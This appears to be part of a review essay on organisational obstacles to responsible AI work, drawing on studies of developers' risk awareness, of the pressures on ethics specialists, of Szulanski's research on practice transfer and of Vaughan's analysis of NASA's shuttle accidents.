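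The survey can't show that policies cause people to test more, because a company that already does red-teaming may write a policy to describe it. People who only used generative AI at work could also take the survey, so some respondents may never have built a product with it. Google funded the research, and a large Californian technology company helped recruit the interviewees, though the researchers promised them that the company would not see their answers.

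### Developers who see no risk in their own work

Nahar and colleagues observed an organisation with a committed governance team that supplied templates, training and personal coaching. The organisation's data scientists still showed little interest. When the researchers asked one of them about possible concerns, he or she immediately answered, "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project." The researchers suspected that developers had learned from news coverage to think only of bias by race or gender, and so felt free to move on if their project involved neither.

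They therefore built a tool that uses a language model to write short stories about harm that the developer's own project could cause. They call these "sticky stories" and design them to be concrete, severe, surprising, varied and relevant. In one, software that schedules repairs gives low priority to a building's accessible lift because only one employee uses it. The lift breaks down and traps him for hours.

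To test the stories, the researchers recruited 29 practitioners through advertisements about evaluating AI in general, because people with no interest in responsible AI would be unlikely to volunteer for a study of it. Each participant first looked for possible harms in their own project without stories. For a second task, some received sticky stories and the others ordinary stories of about the same length.

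| Stories in the second task | Average time without stories | Average time with stories | New categories of harm found with stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.5 minutes | 8.3 minutes | 0.31 |
| Sticky | 5.4 minutes | 16.6 minutes | 1.38 |

The new categories of harm are better evidence than the time participants spent on the task, since a slow participant may be confused or reading more stories. One person spent 31 minutes and read five stories. The stories made little difference to the few participants who already cared strongly about the subject. The clearest changes were in people who had been indifferent or hostile. One man had dismissed responsible AI as irrelevant to his work on code generation, but later admitted that the software might be biased against code written in languages other than English.

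The trial was small, a researcher sat with each participant, and nobody had to choose between fixing a fault and meeting a deadline. Two months later, the researchers wrote to 25 of the participants and nine replied. Of these, the six who had read sticky stories reported practical changes, such as stricter checks on training data, but people who had made changes may have been more likely to reply. The trial shows that a well-chosen example can help a developer recognise a risk, but it gives only weak evidence that the developer will then change the product.

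### The risk to the person who objects

An employee who recognises a risk can also find it awkward to raise. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, most of whom were working or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. Product staff were usually friendly to them and often agreed with their aims. But promotions on product teams depended on launches and usage figures, so a specialist who asked for a delay was asking colleagues to act against their own interests.

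One interviewee, whom the researchers call Sam, said that openly pressing for more caution was "a risky thing to do" and meant appealing to the company's leaders. Another, Dave, had started the AI ethics work at his previous company. He left because he expected that one day he would find a serious fault just before a launch and have to become a whistleblower without protection. Several interviewees thought the risk was greater for women and people from minorities, who were often the most willing to speak up. Many mentioned Timnit Gebru's departure from Google.

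The employees interviewed were afraid, but the interviews do not show how often companies punish people for objecting. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, and many refused to take part because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. The worst experiences may therefore be missing, though people with complaints may also have been more eager to talk. Fear can still keep employees from warning an executive who would have welcomed the warning.

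Some specialists reduced the risk by changing how they spoke. One avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and told product teams that she was there to help them make a better product. This is a sensible way to get teams to listen, but it works best for faults that customers also dislike. It would be harder to use against a flattering chatbot that people enjoy.

Frequent reorganisations undid much of this work. One intern had three managers in three months and could not find out what earlier staff had tried. Specialists who relied on personal contacts had to start again whenever a reorganisation broke up a team. Ali and colleagues also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. Six replies are far too few to generalise from, but they fit the interviews with product managers who assumed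 that another team was handling the risk.

### Szulanski on why good practices do not spread

Companies had trouble sharing knowledge internally long before they had AI products. *Exploring Internal Stickiness* (Szulanski, 1996) studied 122 attempts to copy a successful practice, such as a procedure for developing software, from one part of a company to another. For each attempt, Szulanski sent a questionnaire to the unit that had the practice, the unit receiving it and a third party. He collected 271 questionnaires at eight companies, including Chevron and Rank Xerox.

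Managers usually blamed such difficulties on jealousy, poor incentives or people's dislike of ideas from elsewhere. Szulanski used a statistical method that weights each barrier by how strongly it contributes to the overall link with difficulty. The largest weight, 0.53, went to the receiving unit's lack of "absorptive capacity", the existing knowledge that people need to recognise the value of something new and use it. Uncertainty about why the practice worked had a weight of 0.34, and a distant or difficult relationship between the two units had a weight of 0.33. The receiver's lack of motivation had a weight of only 0.18, and the source's 0.05.

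The main analysis used only 87 of the questionnaires because of missing answers. When Szulanski dropped one measure and could include 142, the same three barriers ranked highest. He concluded that companies should not rely on incentives alone but should also help units learn, build closer relationships between them, and work out why a practice succeeds before trying to copy it.

Deng and colleagues describe AI engineers who can't explain a fairness test to a manager, and compliance staff who can't turn a policy into instructions for engineers. Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle dealt with both problems by giving product teams a security adviser and tools they could use without being experts.

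Szulanski's sample probably made motivation look less important than it is for safety work. He chose companies that were already eager to share good practices, which limited how much motivation could vary. He also found few failed or abandoned transfers, which are the most likely to involve a unit that refused. And the receiving unit normally expected to gain from the practice, whereas a product team that adopts a safeguard may lose users or miss a launch date. His results are much more useful for making a safeguard work after a company has decided to adopt it than for explaining why executives reject one.

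### Vaughan on how an organisation hides risk from itself

In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan offers a different explanation, based on two accidents at NASA. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986 after rubber seals failed in one of its booster rockets, and Columbia was lost in 2003 after a piece of foam struck it. NASA had known about damaged seals and loose foam for years. Each safe return made the damage look more normal, until engineers accepted it as an ordinary part of flying.

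Senior officials did not intervene, and Vaughan attributes this partly to "structural secrecy". The division of work, and people's dependence on others for information, can hide how serious a problem is from those responsible for oversight, even when nobody is concealing anything. NASA's launch review had four levels, but the higher levels relied on evidence and conclusions from the project engineers. Once those engineers had judged the damage acceptable, each level passed the judgement upwards. The agency's safety staff could not run their own tests to challenge it.

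In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recalled that she had expected to find misconduct, since an official inquiry had accused NASA's managers of breaking rules to keep to the schedule. In the thirteenth month of her research, she discovered that the supposed violations she had chosen to examine complied with NASA's rules. She eventually drew on a collection of more than 122,000 pages of documents and concluded that the launch was a mistake made by people who believed they were acting properly.

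Structural secrecy explains the years of inaction better than it explains the final hours. Before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying below 53°F (12°C). Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes how the company's managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them. The temperature at lift-off was 36°F (2°C). The managers may have sincerely thought the risk was acceptable, as Vaughan argues, but they had heard the engineers' objection.

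Her idea fits the product manager who trusted that his colleagues had approved the product. It also fits the OpenAI leaders who resumed hacking tests in July 2026 without hearing what another team had seen in May. It fits less well with the many accounts in which specialists explained a risk to a leader who then refused to delay the launch, because the division of work had not hidden the risk from that leader.

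### Understanding, incentives or authority

Researchers disagree about which obstacle companies should tackle first, and the answer matters because the remedies differ.

If people mainly lack understanding, companies should give staff job-specific training, show them convincing examples, and employ people who can translate between researchers and product teams. This is the least disruptive remedy, and the sticky stories give it some experimental support. Ordinary training is less promising. The organisation that Nahar and colleagues observed already had plenty of it, along with coaching and templates, and its developers still saw no reason to take part.

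If incentives are the problem, safety has to count in promotions and company goals. Dave told Ali and colleagues that persuading the chief executive to make fairness or ethics one of the company's main measures of success "would have just changed everything." But someone has to define that measure. When one specialist recommended fairness tests, engineers asked him whether the pass mark was 80% or 85%, and he often had no clear answer. A badly chosen target could reward staff for improving a score without making the product any less harmful.

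Researchers also disagree about using profit to argue for responsible AI. Many specialists tell executives that it protects the company's reputation and reduces its legal risks, and the review contains reports that this works. Other researchers warn that a company persuaded this way will act only when safety is profitable. Regulation can change whether it is, and staff often cite new laws to get funding for their work. Deng and colleagues warn, however, that companies may respond with committees and paperwork that satisfy a regulator but leave the product unchanged.

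People who think the main problem is authority want safety staff to be able to require changes before a product launch. NASA's experience suggests that safety staff with this power also need independent funding. After Challenger, a presidential commission recommended a safety office with its own funding and direct authority over safety staff throughout the agency. NASA created the office without that authority, and safety staff at its centres still got their funding from the activities they were supposed to check. Vaughan reports that the investigators of the Columbia accident found this arrangement still in place 17 years later.

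Giving specialists more power has drawbacks too. Product managers who already assume that another team handles the risks may give them even less attention once that team has a veto. The specialists would also depend on product staff to recognise a fault and tell them in time.

The best approach probably depends on whose decision needs to change. A developer who sees no risk needs a good example, because an order from above may produce only a completed form. If an executive understands the risk and still prefers to launch, only different incentives or someone else's authority is likely to change the result. The evidence that better understanding helps includes a controlled comparison, but it involved only 29 people and no real launch. The evidence about executives who understand the risk and prefer to launch comes from far more workplaces, but consists mostly of people's own accounts.

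A company could compare the remedies by assigning a safety adviser to some product teams, giving other teams an adviser who can also delay a launch, and measuring how many known faults each group fixes before release. Companies already have the skills to do this because they run A/B tests on their customers. They would need enough teams for a fair comparison, and executives willing to let some of the advisers delay launches.
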